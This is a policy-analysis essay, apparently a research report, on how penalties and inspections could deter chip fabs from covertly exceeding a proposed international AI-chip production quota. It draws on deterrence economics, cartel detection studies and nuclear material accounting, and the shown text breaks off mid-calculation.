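# Deterring covert overproduction of AI chips under a fab quota

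## The quota and the ways to exceed it

A fab quota is a legal limit on the number of AI chips, or the amount of computing capacity, that a semiconductor fabrication plant (a "fab") may produce in a given period. No such quota exists yet. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements to slow or halt dangerous AI development, and it relies on the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. A binding quota also raises the price of chips, which makes secret production more profitable. An undeclared run is production that a fab hides from inspectors or reports as something else. Since nobody has ever enforced a fab quota, the evidence on deterring undeclared runs has to come from export controls, antitrust, fisheries, oil quotas and the phase-out of CFCs, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer.

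### From wafer to accelerator

An AI accelerator is a package of chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Production begins when a fab feeds a blank silicon disc, 300 mm across, into the line, which is called a wafer start. Lithography machines print the circuit onto the wafer layer by layer, with chemical steps in between. The most advanced processes (the "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" generations) need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, all of which are made by one Dutch company, ASML. The finished wafer carries dozens of copies of the same circuit. At wafer test, probes check each copy electrically, and the share that works is called the yield. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies.

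These logic dies do the calculating, but they need very fast memory beside them. Memory makers supply it as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a vertical stack of memory dies. Advanced packaging then joins logic to memory. In the dominant process, CoWoS, the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. If a package fails final test, the manufacturer also loses the good dies and memory inside it.

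Two of these steps are dominated by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced logic production at about 90 percent, and TSMC also runs the CoWoS lines. Its share of the whole foundry market, including old processes, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts the next largest foundries, Samsung of South Korea and SMIC of China, at 5.9 percent and 5.4 percent. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. These shares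 can change quickly, as Samsung's was 21 percent one quarter earlier.

For a quota, the share of each step's output that goes into AI matters as much as who runs the step. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90 percent of the world's HBM and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic capacity. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took most of the rest. Extra AI wafers would therefore be much easier to hide among other production than extra stacks of HBM.

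### What a quota could count

Wafer starts are the simplest unit for the quota, since wafers are large and are processed in only a few buildings. But the number of accelerators a wafer produces depends on the design and the yield. Nvidia's B200 accelerator uses two logic dies of about 800 mm² each, and roughly 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At a 60 percent yield, Epoch AI's central estimate, 36 of them work, enough for 18 accelerators. The same wafer produces 12 accelerators at a 40 percent yield and 21 at 70 percent.

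Counting good dies removes that slack and makes the quota depend on the fab's own test records. Counting finished accelerators is easier to audit, because there are fewer of them and their memory is visible, but dies and HBM could accumulate uncounted earlier in the supply chain. It would also push designers towards bigger packages, because a quota on units would count a B200 with 192 GB of memory the same as an older H100 with 80 GB.

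Computing capacity is the unit closest to what the drafters of these agreements care about. It is usually measured in "H100-equivalents", which rate every chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. But the parties would argue over the formula, and firms would always have an incentive to underrate their chips. The choice of unit also affects when a chip is counted, because a logic die leaves the fab ten to sixteen weeks before the finished product ships, depending on which of Epoch's estimates one uses. A chip counted as a die could therefore fall under an earlier year's quota than if it were counted as a finished accelerator.

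### Production limits in the draft agreements

Few proposals for international AI agreements include caps on chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing such agreements and finds caps in two. One of the two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), lists production quotas with export controls and licensing as the regulatory part of a "Compute Pause Button".

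The other is a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. Article VI covers chip production and is mostly about tracking. Monitoring starts at fabrication and covers logic dies, HBM, packaging, testing and assembly. Any plant where monitoring is not feasible, or not yet in place, must stop making AI chips. The article's seventh and last paragraph allows the agreement's Executive Council to cap total annual production. The cap is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, without building up a surplus that would help a country race ahead after quitting the agreement. The paragraph gives no number for the cap and no rule for dividing the total among countries,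 companies or fabs.

In the notes to Article VI, Scher and colleagues treat a ban on all new AI chips as the fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They prefer to keep production going for the chips' peaceful uses, and they point out that even a ban would need some monitoring to confirm that the fabs were making only other products. A ban would still be easier to check. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the technology for verifying that a fab has shut down as highly ready. They give only a medium rating to fab inspections, which might check, for example, that a fab stays within a maximum number of chips. Satellites and electricity meters can show that a plant is idle, but not whether it made 1.0 million chips or 1.1 million.

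Other proposals include monitoring without a cap. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe fab inspections that would use resident cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to look for unauthorised production. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list three proposals with fab inspections and two with caps, with no overlap. This separation partly reflects how the proposals are labelled, because Article VI requires monitoring inside production facilities and leaves the methods to an annex.

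There is much less on penalties. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention fines and the seizure of illicit chips as examples. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection, despite the words "enforcement mechanisms" in their subtitle. They explicitly leave out, among other things, the response to a violation and what that response would need in order to deter.

### Scarcity rent and who collects it

Each extra chip earns the cheater a scarcity rent, r, equal to the price of a chip under the quota minus the cost of making it. Cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty per chip exceeds r.

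Even without a quota, the gap between a chip's price and its production cost is wide. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a chip-level gross margin near 80 percent, which implies a price of about $32,000 and a margin of about $25,600. Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins, so the true margin per chip is likely smaller. Part of the margin also repays research, but that money is already spent when someone decides whether to make one more chip, so the whole margin is an incentive to overproduce. If a quota pushed the price to $48,000, the margin r would rise to $41,600.

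No one knows how much a quota would raise the price of AI chips, but the 2023 shortage gives a hint. TSMC's packaging capacity, rather than demand, limited the number of chips that year, and Nvidia's partners sold H100s for $30,000 to $40,000, Tom's Hardware reported in 2024. One analyst estimated that an H100 cost about $3,100 to make.

Very little of this money reaches the foundry. Epoch prices the B200's wafer at $17,000. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. If that company-wide average applies to this product, TSMC earns about $11,300 on a wafer, while the designer's margin on the 18 accelerators it yields is about $460,000. Packaging brings TSMC roughly another $1,100 of revenue per accelerator. Even if the extra wafer and packaging cost TSMC nothing, its revenue from them would be about 8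 percent of the designer's margin.

A foundry that made undeclared wafers at its ordinary prices would take most of the risk for a small part of the gain. To earn more, it could sell finished accelerators itself, but it would need a design, a supply of HBM, software that makes the chips usable, and buyers who wouldn't ask where the chips came from. Or it could collude with a designer, which has all of these and could pay it a share. Collusion would involve at least two companies in the secret, and usually three, because a separate company usually supplies the memory. Samsung is an exception worth watching, because it both makes HBM and runs a foundry.

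A quota could change this division of the rent, because whoever holds the scarce permission to produce can charge for it. If the fab held the quota, TSMC could raise its wafer prices until it captured much of the rent. It has the leverage to do so. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources heard an increasingly explicit assertion of bargaining power in TSMC's latest earnings call. At ten times today's wafer price, the foundry would collect about $8,500 more per accelerator and would itself be tempted to produce undeclared wafers. If the designer held the quota, the foundry's incentive to do so would stay about the same.

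Brokers and buyers can also capture some of the rent. If a designer keeps its list price below the market-clearing price to please regular customers, whoever gets an allocation gains the difference, whether they use the chips or resell them. A broker gains similarly by buying undeclared chips at a discount from a nervous seller. Further up the supply chain, memory makers take a growing share. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

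### Five ways to cheat

The crudest way to exceed the quota is to start more wafers than the fab declares. Epoch estimates that the world's fabs shipped about 1.1 million advanced wafers, for all purposes, in the last quarter of 2025. One percent of that would supply the logic for nearly 200,000 B200s. The memory for those accelerators would cost about $570 million, or about 5 percent of all HBM sales that quarter, so it would be harder to hide in the accounts than the extra wafers.

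A fab can also declare every wafer but understate its yield. If 60 percent of the dies work and the fab reports 50 percent, six good dies per wafer go unreported, a sixth of the real output. Outsiders would struggle to show that the lower figure is false, because yield varies with the design and usually improves as a process matures. Epoch's range for the B200 runs from 40 to 70 percent.

A manufacturer could also exceed the quota by recording usable dies as scrap. It may report yield honestly up to wafer test, then divert good dies through the waste stream, or divert finished accelerators after faking a failure in the final test. Article V of the MIRI draft partly addresses this. It treats broken and defective AI chips as working ones until the agreement's technical body has certified their destruction, and it forbids salvaging parts without permission. Whether a bare die counts as an "AI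 chip" depends on definitions that the draft leaves to an annex.

A fab could also falsely label its output, reporting AI chips as, say, networking processors. Scher and colleagues say AI chips are easily distinguishable by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication, yet elsewhere in the commentary on the same article they note how hard it is to tell a chip's function from the outside. Both can be true at different stages of production. A finished accelerator can be identified by its memory, but a wafer has no HBM attached yet, and telling what its circuits do requires examining the design.

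The last method is a hidden production line. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a covert fab for frontier chips infeasible today, and expect it to remain so for some years, because such a plant would have to be so large and complex. A secret packaging line seems more plausible, since it could use dies that a declared fab had written off, though it would still need HBM.

### Cheating by firms and cheating by states

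A firm deceiving its own government and a state deceiving the other parties to the agreement could each use all five methods, but the two cases call for different remedies. When a firm cheats, the host state (the country where the fab is located) supports the inspectors and can search offices, seize records and prosecute. The firm's motive is money, so a large enough expected loss should outweigh r.

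A state that cheats wants the chips themselves, because they give it computing power that its rivals believe it lacks. The market price of an accelerator may badly understate the value of that advantage, and a fine that the state levies on its own chipmaker only moves money within the country. The state can also order the firm to cooperate and shield the staff who do. The cap in Article VI is meant to address this danger, particularly from countries that stockpile and then withdraw. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. In a case between state cheating and a firm cheating for profit, a government orders nothing but avoids looking, so inspectors have to counter the firm's profit motive without help from the local police.

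## Expected penalty against profit per chip

Whether an undeclared run pays depends on the scarcity rent r, on the chance p that the authorities find, prove and punish the run, and on the total penalty F that the violator then bears for each undeclared chip. The rule connecting the three goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968 and treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and money in other ways. If Y is the gain from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the function that turns money into utility, the offender expects

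p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Someone who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average amount of money, so the expression simplifies to Y − pf. For an undeclared chip, the gain is r and the penalty is F, so the expected profit is r − pF. Cheating therefore loses money on average when pF exceeds r, which is the deterrence condition.

p is the probability that an undeclared run is noticed, proved and punished. If inspectors notice half of all undeclared runs, prove 60 percent of those they notice, and punish two-thirds of those they prove, p is only 0.2. F includes any profit that the authorities take back, because Becker's formula includes the gain Y whether or not the offender is punished.

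### The base example

In an illustrative case, a company makes 100,000 accelerators above its quota. Each costs $10,000 to make and sells for $50,000, so the profit per chip, r, is $40,000 and the run earns $4 billion. If p is 0.2, F must exceed $200,000 per chip, or $20 billion for the whole run. Taking back the profit accounts for $40,000 of that. If inspectors seize the chips before the company sells them, it also loses the $10,000 spent making each one, so seizure amounts to a penalty of $50,000 per chip, a quarter of what is needed. Seizure alone would deter the company only if p were above 0.8.

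Suppose demand surges and the price doubles to $100,000. The production cost stays the same, so r more than doubles, to $90,000. To restore deterrence, either F must rise to $450,000 or p must rise to 0.45. A penalty fixed in dollars that was just sufficient before is now less than half of what is needed. A penalty set as a multiple of the market price works better because it rises with the price. At p = 0.2, a penalty of five times the price is always enough, because the expected penalty then equals the full price, which is always more than r.

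Several companies may share the rent. If a foundry, a designer and a memory maker can divide the $40,000 as they like, they will go ahead whenever it exceeds the sum of their expected penalties, regardless of which of them the authorities punish. But dividing it freely requires side payments, which leave evidence. If the partners dare not make them, deterring one company essential to the run is enough. A foundry that earned $3,000 per chip from the run would drop out once its own penalty passed $15,000 per chip.

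### Graduated penalties and the size of the run

A penalty that deters a run of one size may not deter a larger one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. To deter each further step, the penalty has to rise with the offence, which Stigler called marginal deterrence. In the base example, a flat fine of $20 billion has an expected value of $4 billion, which just equals the gain from 100,000 chips. A company that made 200,000 would gain $8 billion and face the same expected fine. Setting the penalty per chip solves this because the expected penalty grows in proportion to the gain.

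Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied offences that vary in scale but face the same rate of monitoring. They concluded that expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. This supports a tolerance band for small overruns at a fab, since a few hundred extra dies may only mean that the yield was better than planned. However, every fab will be tempted to use the whole band.

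In the base example, p and r stay the same however many chips the company makes, so its best choice is all or nothing. If F is $150,000, each undeclared chip earns an expected $10,000, and the company profits most by making as many as it can. In practice p probably rises with the size of the run. One reason, given by Stigler, is that if each offence carries a chance q of detection, the authorities detect at least one of n offences with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At 2.2 percent per batch, the risk is 20 percent over ten batches and 36 percent over twenty. Investigators also learn an offender's habits and work harder on larger cases.

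Suppose p starts at 0.1 for a very small run and rises by 0.01 for every 10,000 chips, reaching 0.2 at 100,000. With F at $200,000, a run of 100,000 breaks even. For a run of 50,000, p is 0.15 and the expected profit is $10,000 per chip, or $500 million in total. So a penalty set to deter the large run leaves a smaller one profitable. To deter even the smallest run, F would have to exceed $400,000.

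Covert supply also lowers the price. If every 10,000 undeclared chips reduce it by $1,000, the rent on a run of 100,000 falls from $40,000 to $30,000 per chip. The table gives the most profitable run and its expected profit under these illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | F = $150,000 | F = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p fixed at 0.2, price fixed | As many chips as the fab can make, at $10,000 each | No profit at any size |
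| p rises with the run, price fixed | 83,000 chips, $1.04 billion | 50,000 chips, $500 million |
| p fixed at 0.2, price falls with the run | 50,000 chips, $250 million | None |
| p rises and price falls | 50,000 chips, $625 million | 33,000 chips, $333 million |

Covert sales also lower the price a company gets for its declared chips, by ten cents per covert chip in this example. A designer with 400,000 declared chips would lose $40,000 on them for every covert chip, which cancels the rent even without a penalty. Large legal sellers thus have a much stronger reason of their own to respect the quota than small ones do. If the covert chips go to buyers whom the legal market does not serve, such as a government under export controls, the legal price may hardly move, which would remove this restraint.

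### High fines with few inspections

Since only the product pF matters to an offender who is indifferent to risk, the authorities can replace inspections with larger penalties. A p of 0.02 with an F of $2 million deters the base run as well as a p of 0.2 with an F of $200,000, and needs far fewer inspectors. Becker saw that because detection costs money and a fine only transfers it, a government that wants to save should push p towards zero and raise the fine to match.

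Polinsky and Shavell (2005) argue in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that as long as the fine is below the offender's wealth, the state can raise it and spend less on detection without changing the expected fine. The best fine is therefore the offender's entire wealth. The best detection probability p still leaves some offences undeterred, because stopping the last few costs more than it is worth.

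However, their theory bases the fine on harm, while the deterrence condition bases it on the offender's gain. When p is fixed, Polinsky and Shavell's basic formula sets the fine at the harm divided by p, so that people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. That suits pollution better than a chip quota, because the quota's drafters do not want companies to pay to exceed the limit and would struggle to price the harm from one more accelerator. Stigler doubted that society places any value on an offender's gain. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the gain has no value, society would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

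Very high fines may be impossible to collect. An F of $2 million comes to $200 billion on the base run, and a company that cannot pay is judgment-proof. Fines in practice have also been far lower than the theory recommends. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33 percent of the harm they caused, though it excluded restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. An F of five times the gain would depart sharply from that record.

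Wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence, because a company compares what it expects to lose by cheating with what it expects to lose by complying. If honest fabs also risk punishment, the difference shrinks. Polinsky and Shavell express this by multiplying the expected fine by one minus the sum of the rates of mistaken acquittal and mistaken conviction. Here p already accounts for failures to convict, so the condition becomes (p − w)F > r, where w is the chance that an honest fab receives the same punishment. With p at 0.2 and w at 0.05, the minimum F rises from $200,000 to about $267,000.

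An honest fab faces a real risk of being fined by mistake, because a month of low yield looks much like a month of hiding good dies. A 5 percent chance of a mistaken $20 billion fine would cost an honest company $1 billion on average. The company might well refuse to operate on those terms, or its government might refuse to sign the agreement.

Very high penalties may also reduce p. Becker noted that juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may put more effort into hiding. If doubling F to $400,000 made p fall to 0.1 for either reason, the expected penalty would stay at $40,000.

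Attitudes to risk also affect how well a larger F can substitute for a smaller p. A risk-averse offender fears a small chance of ruin more than pF suggests, so a high penalty works especially well on him. A risk-seeking offender responds more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in F. A company with many shareholders may be close to risk-neutral, but its managers could lose their careers and are probably more cautious. A foundry near bankruptcy is more worrying because its owners have reason to gamble. They would keep the profits of a successful run and could lose little more if it failed.

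### How often authorities catch cartels

There are no data on p for undeclared chips. The most studied estimates for a secret offence by companies come from antitrust. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that US authorities had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. They based this on the lifetimes of cartels that the Justice Department had prosecuted, and assumed that cartels form and end at constant average rates. Under that assumption, the yearly chance of a cartel ending is roughly one divided by the average lifetime, so cartels that last six years on average have about a 17 percent chance of ending in any given year.

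Later work with the same kind of model gives similar or somewhat higher figures. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, by Harrington and Wei, reports estimates of around 13 percent a year for the European Union and one of 24 percent for more than 20 developing countries. The newest estimate, from Galano and García Oré's *Probability of Cartel Detection* (2026), is 18 to 31 percent for Peru, with a midpoint of 25. In *A Tip of the Iceberg* (2013), Peter Ormosi used a different method, borrowed from ecologists who estimate animal populations by catching, releasing and recatching animals. He found that authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms that join cartels.

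The duration estimates share a serious weakness, because researchers can measure only the cartels that were caught. Harrington and Wei showed that if all cartels face the same risks, the discovered ones are a fair sample, and their average lifetime is correct for the rest. But the 13 to 17 percent yearly chance of ending includes cartels that collapse by themselves, when members quarrel or the market changes, so it is not a detection rate. A 17 percent chance of ending could be entirely the chance of discovery, or it could combine a 15 percent chance of collapse with only about a 2 percent chance of discovery. Researchers therefore cannot tell from lifetimes alone whether almost all cartels escape discovery or almost none do.

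Differences between cartels can also bias the estimate of their average lifetime. Unstable cartels often break up unnoticed, which raises the estimate, while easily discovered cartels are overrepresented, which lowers it. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations the net error was below 20 percent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many cartels ended because they were discovered.

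A yearly rate also has to be converted before it can be used as p, because p covers the whole life of an offence. At the usual cartel rate of 15 percent a year, the chance of discovery reaches 0.2, the p in the base example, after about sixteen months, and 0.39 after three years. If the true rate were 2 percent, p for a two-year run would be about 0.04, and F would have to reach roughly $1 million.

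Peru's competition authority calculates fines by dividing the illegal gain by the probability of detection. Since 2021, a decree has set that probability between 26 and 54 percent, depending on the case. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of where the range came from. In the base example, an authority that assumed 54 percent would set F at about $74,000. If the true probability were 25 percent, the expected penalty would be $18,500, less than half the rent.

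It is hard to say whether a fab's p would be higher or lower than a cartel's. An undeclared run may be easier to detect because it uses wafers, memory and machine time, and inspectors may be in the building, while price-fixing needs little more than conversations. But buyers of undeclared accelerators want the chips, so they have less reason to complain than a cartel's customers, who are its victims.

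### Certainty against severity

The simplest version of the model, in which a 10 percent rise in p deters exactly as much as a 10 percent rise in F, does not match research on ordinary crime. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economic literature and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. The US National Institute of Justice's research summary *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) likewise rates the certainty of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows the claim to the certainty of apprehension rather than whatever follows it.

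Becker knew of this pattern and concluded that if offenders respond more to p than to f, they must on balance like risk. That would undo the case for high fines and few inspections, since a small chance of a huge penalty deters such people less than a large chance of a moderate one. But other possible explanations seem more relevant to a chipmaker.

One of them concerns prison. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the first years in jail may hurt most, because of the stigma and because people discount the distant future. Doubling a sentence would then produce much less than double the deterrence. This could apply to an engineer or an executive, but a company that pays $20 billion loses twice as much as one that pays $10 billion, until it runs out of money. Beyond that point, raising the fine adds no deterrence, and only a higher p does.

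Being caught can do harm beyond the legal penalty. A person who is arrested can lose a job and a reputation whatever the sentence, and a foundry could similarly lose customers. Suppose discovery costs the foundry $100,000 per chip in fines and another $100,000 in lost business. Doubling the fine raises the expected loss by half, while doubling p doubles it. The deterrence condition still applies, since F includes the lost business, but the government controls only part of F. The threat of lost business may not deter TSMC much, because customers who want the most advanced chips have few other suppliers.

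People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so a small change in a very low perceived p can have a large effect, as Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) explains, summarising Durlauf and Nagin. A few well-publicised inspections might therefore deter more than the expected penalty calculation implies. A large company with lawyers and years of experience under a quota would probably learn the true value of p, and the effect would then wear off.

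This evidence is mainly about individuals and the police. Companies may behave differently, and antitrust research offers a partial check on that. Davies and Ormosi estimated that competition authorities detect at most a sixth of the total harm cartels could do, and that deterrence removes at least twice as much harm as detection does. The figures come from simulations, since nobody can observe a cartel that never formed. If they are roughly right, companies respond to penalties even where p is low.

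### The Harrington paradox

Some firms comply even when the deterrence condition fails by a wide margin. The economist Winston Harrington described this in 1988, using evidence on US environmental regulation from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Inspectors visited rarely, seldom punished the violations they found, and imposed fines that were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet most firms obeyed the rules. At first glance, this suggests that a fab quota could work with a pF well below r.

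Harrington's explanation was that regulators target their inspections. They rarely inspect a firm with a clean record, but after one violation they watch it closely and punish it more heavily. The firm complies to avoid this treatment, so the real penalty is larger than the fine. A quota authority could copy this by giving trusted fabs lighter checks. It would have to accept less detection, because the threat of closer scrutiny has little effect on a fab that already has inspectors on site every day. The sums are also much larger than in Harrington's setting. If the fine for the base run were $5 billion, the closer supervision would have to cost the company another $15 billion.

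Another explanation is that regulators are lenient with firms that report their own violations. This could apply to a fab that gets a better yield than expected and would rather declare the extra dies than hide them. It does much less to explain why a company would refrain from planned overproduction, because such a company does not intend to report it.

A low inspection rate may also understate the chance of discovery. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that an American who underpaid tax in 1995 could expect to pay back only about two cents for each dollar underpaid, given an audit rate of 1.7 percent and a penalty of 20 percent. Yet employers and banks report much income directly to the tax office, so for many people hiding income is far riskier than the audit rate implies. A fab is in a similar position because its memory suppliers and packaging partners keep records it does not control.

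The paradox may also be weaker than it looks. Norway's pollution agency found no serious violations in 2001, but 80 percent of firms had minor ones. Norwegian law punished serious violations strictly and minor ones lightly, so firms behaved much as Becker would predict. By analogy, small overruns of a chip quota would be common if the penalties for them were weak, and large overruns would be rare only if they were punished severely.

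Finally, some managers obey because they want to see themselves as law-abiding, or because they agree with the rule. Engineers who believed that the quota prevented a catastrophe might refuse to help with an undeclared run however much they were offered. Such motives can outweigh the modest savings from skipping a pollution control, but they are less certain to outweigh a $4 billion gain. The temptation to cheat also grows as the quota tightens and r rises.

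## Detecting undeclared wafer runs

The detection probability p depends first on whether inspectors notice inconsistencies in a fab's figures. They have many chances to do so, because a wafer spends months in the plant and almost every stage leaves a record or uses up something that another company supplied.

### What inspectors could count

Inspectors should first count the blank wafers a fab receives. Only a few companies make 300 mm blanks, and their invoices show how many went to each fab. This gives the maximum number of wafers the fab could have made into chips, but the actual number is lower because fabs also use blanks to test and calibrate their machines. Inspectors would have to account for these test wafers too, since the fab could otherwise print undeclared chips on them.

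Photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns, show what a fab is making. Each design needs its own set, so a fab that labelled AI chips as networking processors would be using masks that didn't match the declared design. Inspectors could seal the masks between declared runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection as the tamper-evident seals used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. But extra copies of a declared chip use the same masks as the legal ones, so masks reveal little about quantity unless someone logs each use.

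Lithography machine logs come closer to measuring how much a fab produces. A machine exposes one field of the wafer at a time, and a die of about 800 mm² nearly fills the largest field it can print. Each die that size therefore needs its own exposure for every layer, so 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each need at least 60,000 exposures per layer. The fab keeps the logs and could edit them, so they would be more reliable if ASML, which services the most advanced machines, also held a copy.

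Wafer test produces a map that marks every die as good or bad. This map is the most direct record of yield, but the fab writes it, so inspectors could retest some of the wafers themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes examining a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check for the required safety hardware. The same samples would also expose false labels on the map. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds independent teardowns, in which engineers take a chip apart to infer its performance, and cooperation from the three main companies that sell chip-design software.

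After the wafer test, the dies need parts from outside the fab. A B200 takes eight stacks of HBM, so 100,000 undeclared B200s would need 800,000 stacks, and only three manufacturers make HBM. Each accelerator also needs a packaging substrate, the small circuit board on which the dies and memory sit. Counting HBM stacks and substrates would not reveal good dies that a fab had stockpiled without packaging them.

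*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how inspectors could compare the serial numbers on finished units in a data centre with those the exporter reported, and notes that this works only if they already have a record of which chips should be there. An undeclared accelerator has no such record, so inspectors would not notice its absence. But if they found one in a data centre, its unlisted number would be strong evidence of undeclared production. They would need to check labels for tampering and confirm the identity of their guides, since one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

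### Why separate counts are harder to falsify

To make 100,000 two-die accelerators covertly, a fab would need about 5,560 extra wafers, assuming 60 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield. The run would add 5,560 blank wafers to a supplier's invoices, at least 333,000 exposures per layer to the lithography logs, 800,000 stacks to a memory maker's sales, and 100,000 substrates to another supplier's books. Changing any one of these figures would create a mismatch with the others, so hiding the run would require several companies to agree on the same false story, and any of their employees could report it.

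If four independent checks each had a 50% chance of missing an undeclared run, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen. But TSMC processes the wafers, tests them and runs the CoWoS packaging lines, so its records of these steps may not be independent. If the same manager can edit all three databases, finding that they match may be no better than checking one. The most valuable records come from companies with no share in the scarcity rent, so records from wafer and substrate suppliers are more useful than those from memory makers.

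Understating the yield defeats the checks on inputs. The blanks, masks and exposures match the declaration because the fab processed the number of wafers it declared. The mismatch appears only in the test results, in the scrap, or later, when the hidden dies need memory and substrates.

### How feasible fab inspection is

Published judgments are mostly favourable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. In 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave fab inspections a lower rating of medium.

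Part of the disagreement is about what inspectors must achieve. They can walk through a fab and count wafer carriers without new technology, but catching a skilled deception is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for auditing AI, whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The scale's creators think its highest levels are not yet feasible. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect and that inspectors will often have to combine several.

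Koopmanschap and Barten consider the tracking of new chips technically sufficient today because so few plants make them. But they assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be the larger obstacle. For example, a foundry's yield is among its most closely guarded commercial secrets, and an inspector who verifies it could leak it to a competitor.

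None of these ratings shows how many missing dies an inspection would find. To work that out, inspectors need an account of what went into the fab and what came out.

### Material balance in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with such accounts for decades. They compare the material that entered a plant with what left it and what is still there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

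Even an honestly run plant rarely scores zero, because instruments make errors and some material stays in the pipes or leaves with the waste. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap is suspicious.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states in the nuclear non-proliferation system declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors then check the declarations with measurements, surveillance and visits to confirm that a plant's layout matches its plans. Baker suggests that similar methods could work at chip fabs, including regular accounts, monitoring of everything that passes the gates, and instruments on the production line.

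Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of the nuclear inspection system. An earlier version focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it. A material balance can cover only plants inspectors know about. This limit matters more for packaging lines than for leading-edge fabs.

Even at a known plant, a small percentage error can conceal a lot of material. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its material accounting has an error of 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

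### How yield noise hides dies

Plutonium missing from an inventory must still be somewhere. Good dies are harder to account for, because nobody knows in advance how many of the dies on a wafer will work.

A fab that processes 240,000 wafers a year with 60 dies on each makes 14.4 million dies, of which 8.64 million are good at a 60 percent yield. If inspectors know the number of wafers exactly but can only estimate the yield, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, their estimate of the number of good dies has a standard deviation of 288,000 (2 percent of 14.4 million).

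This calculation assumes that the error is common to all the wafers, for example because the process turned out slightly better or worse than the inspectors expected. Such an error doesn't average out, however many wafers the fab makes. If each wafer's yield instead varied independently by ten points, the variations would almost cancel out over 240,000 wafers and leave an uncertainty of only about 3,000 dies.

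The inspectors raise an alarm when reported output falls too far below their estimate. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, they must accept shortfalls of up to 1.645 standard deviations, or about 474,000 dies. Now let the fab hide 200,000 good dies, enough for 100,000 two-die accelerators. This moves the expected shortfall by 200,000 / 288,000 = 0.69 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm is

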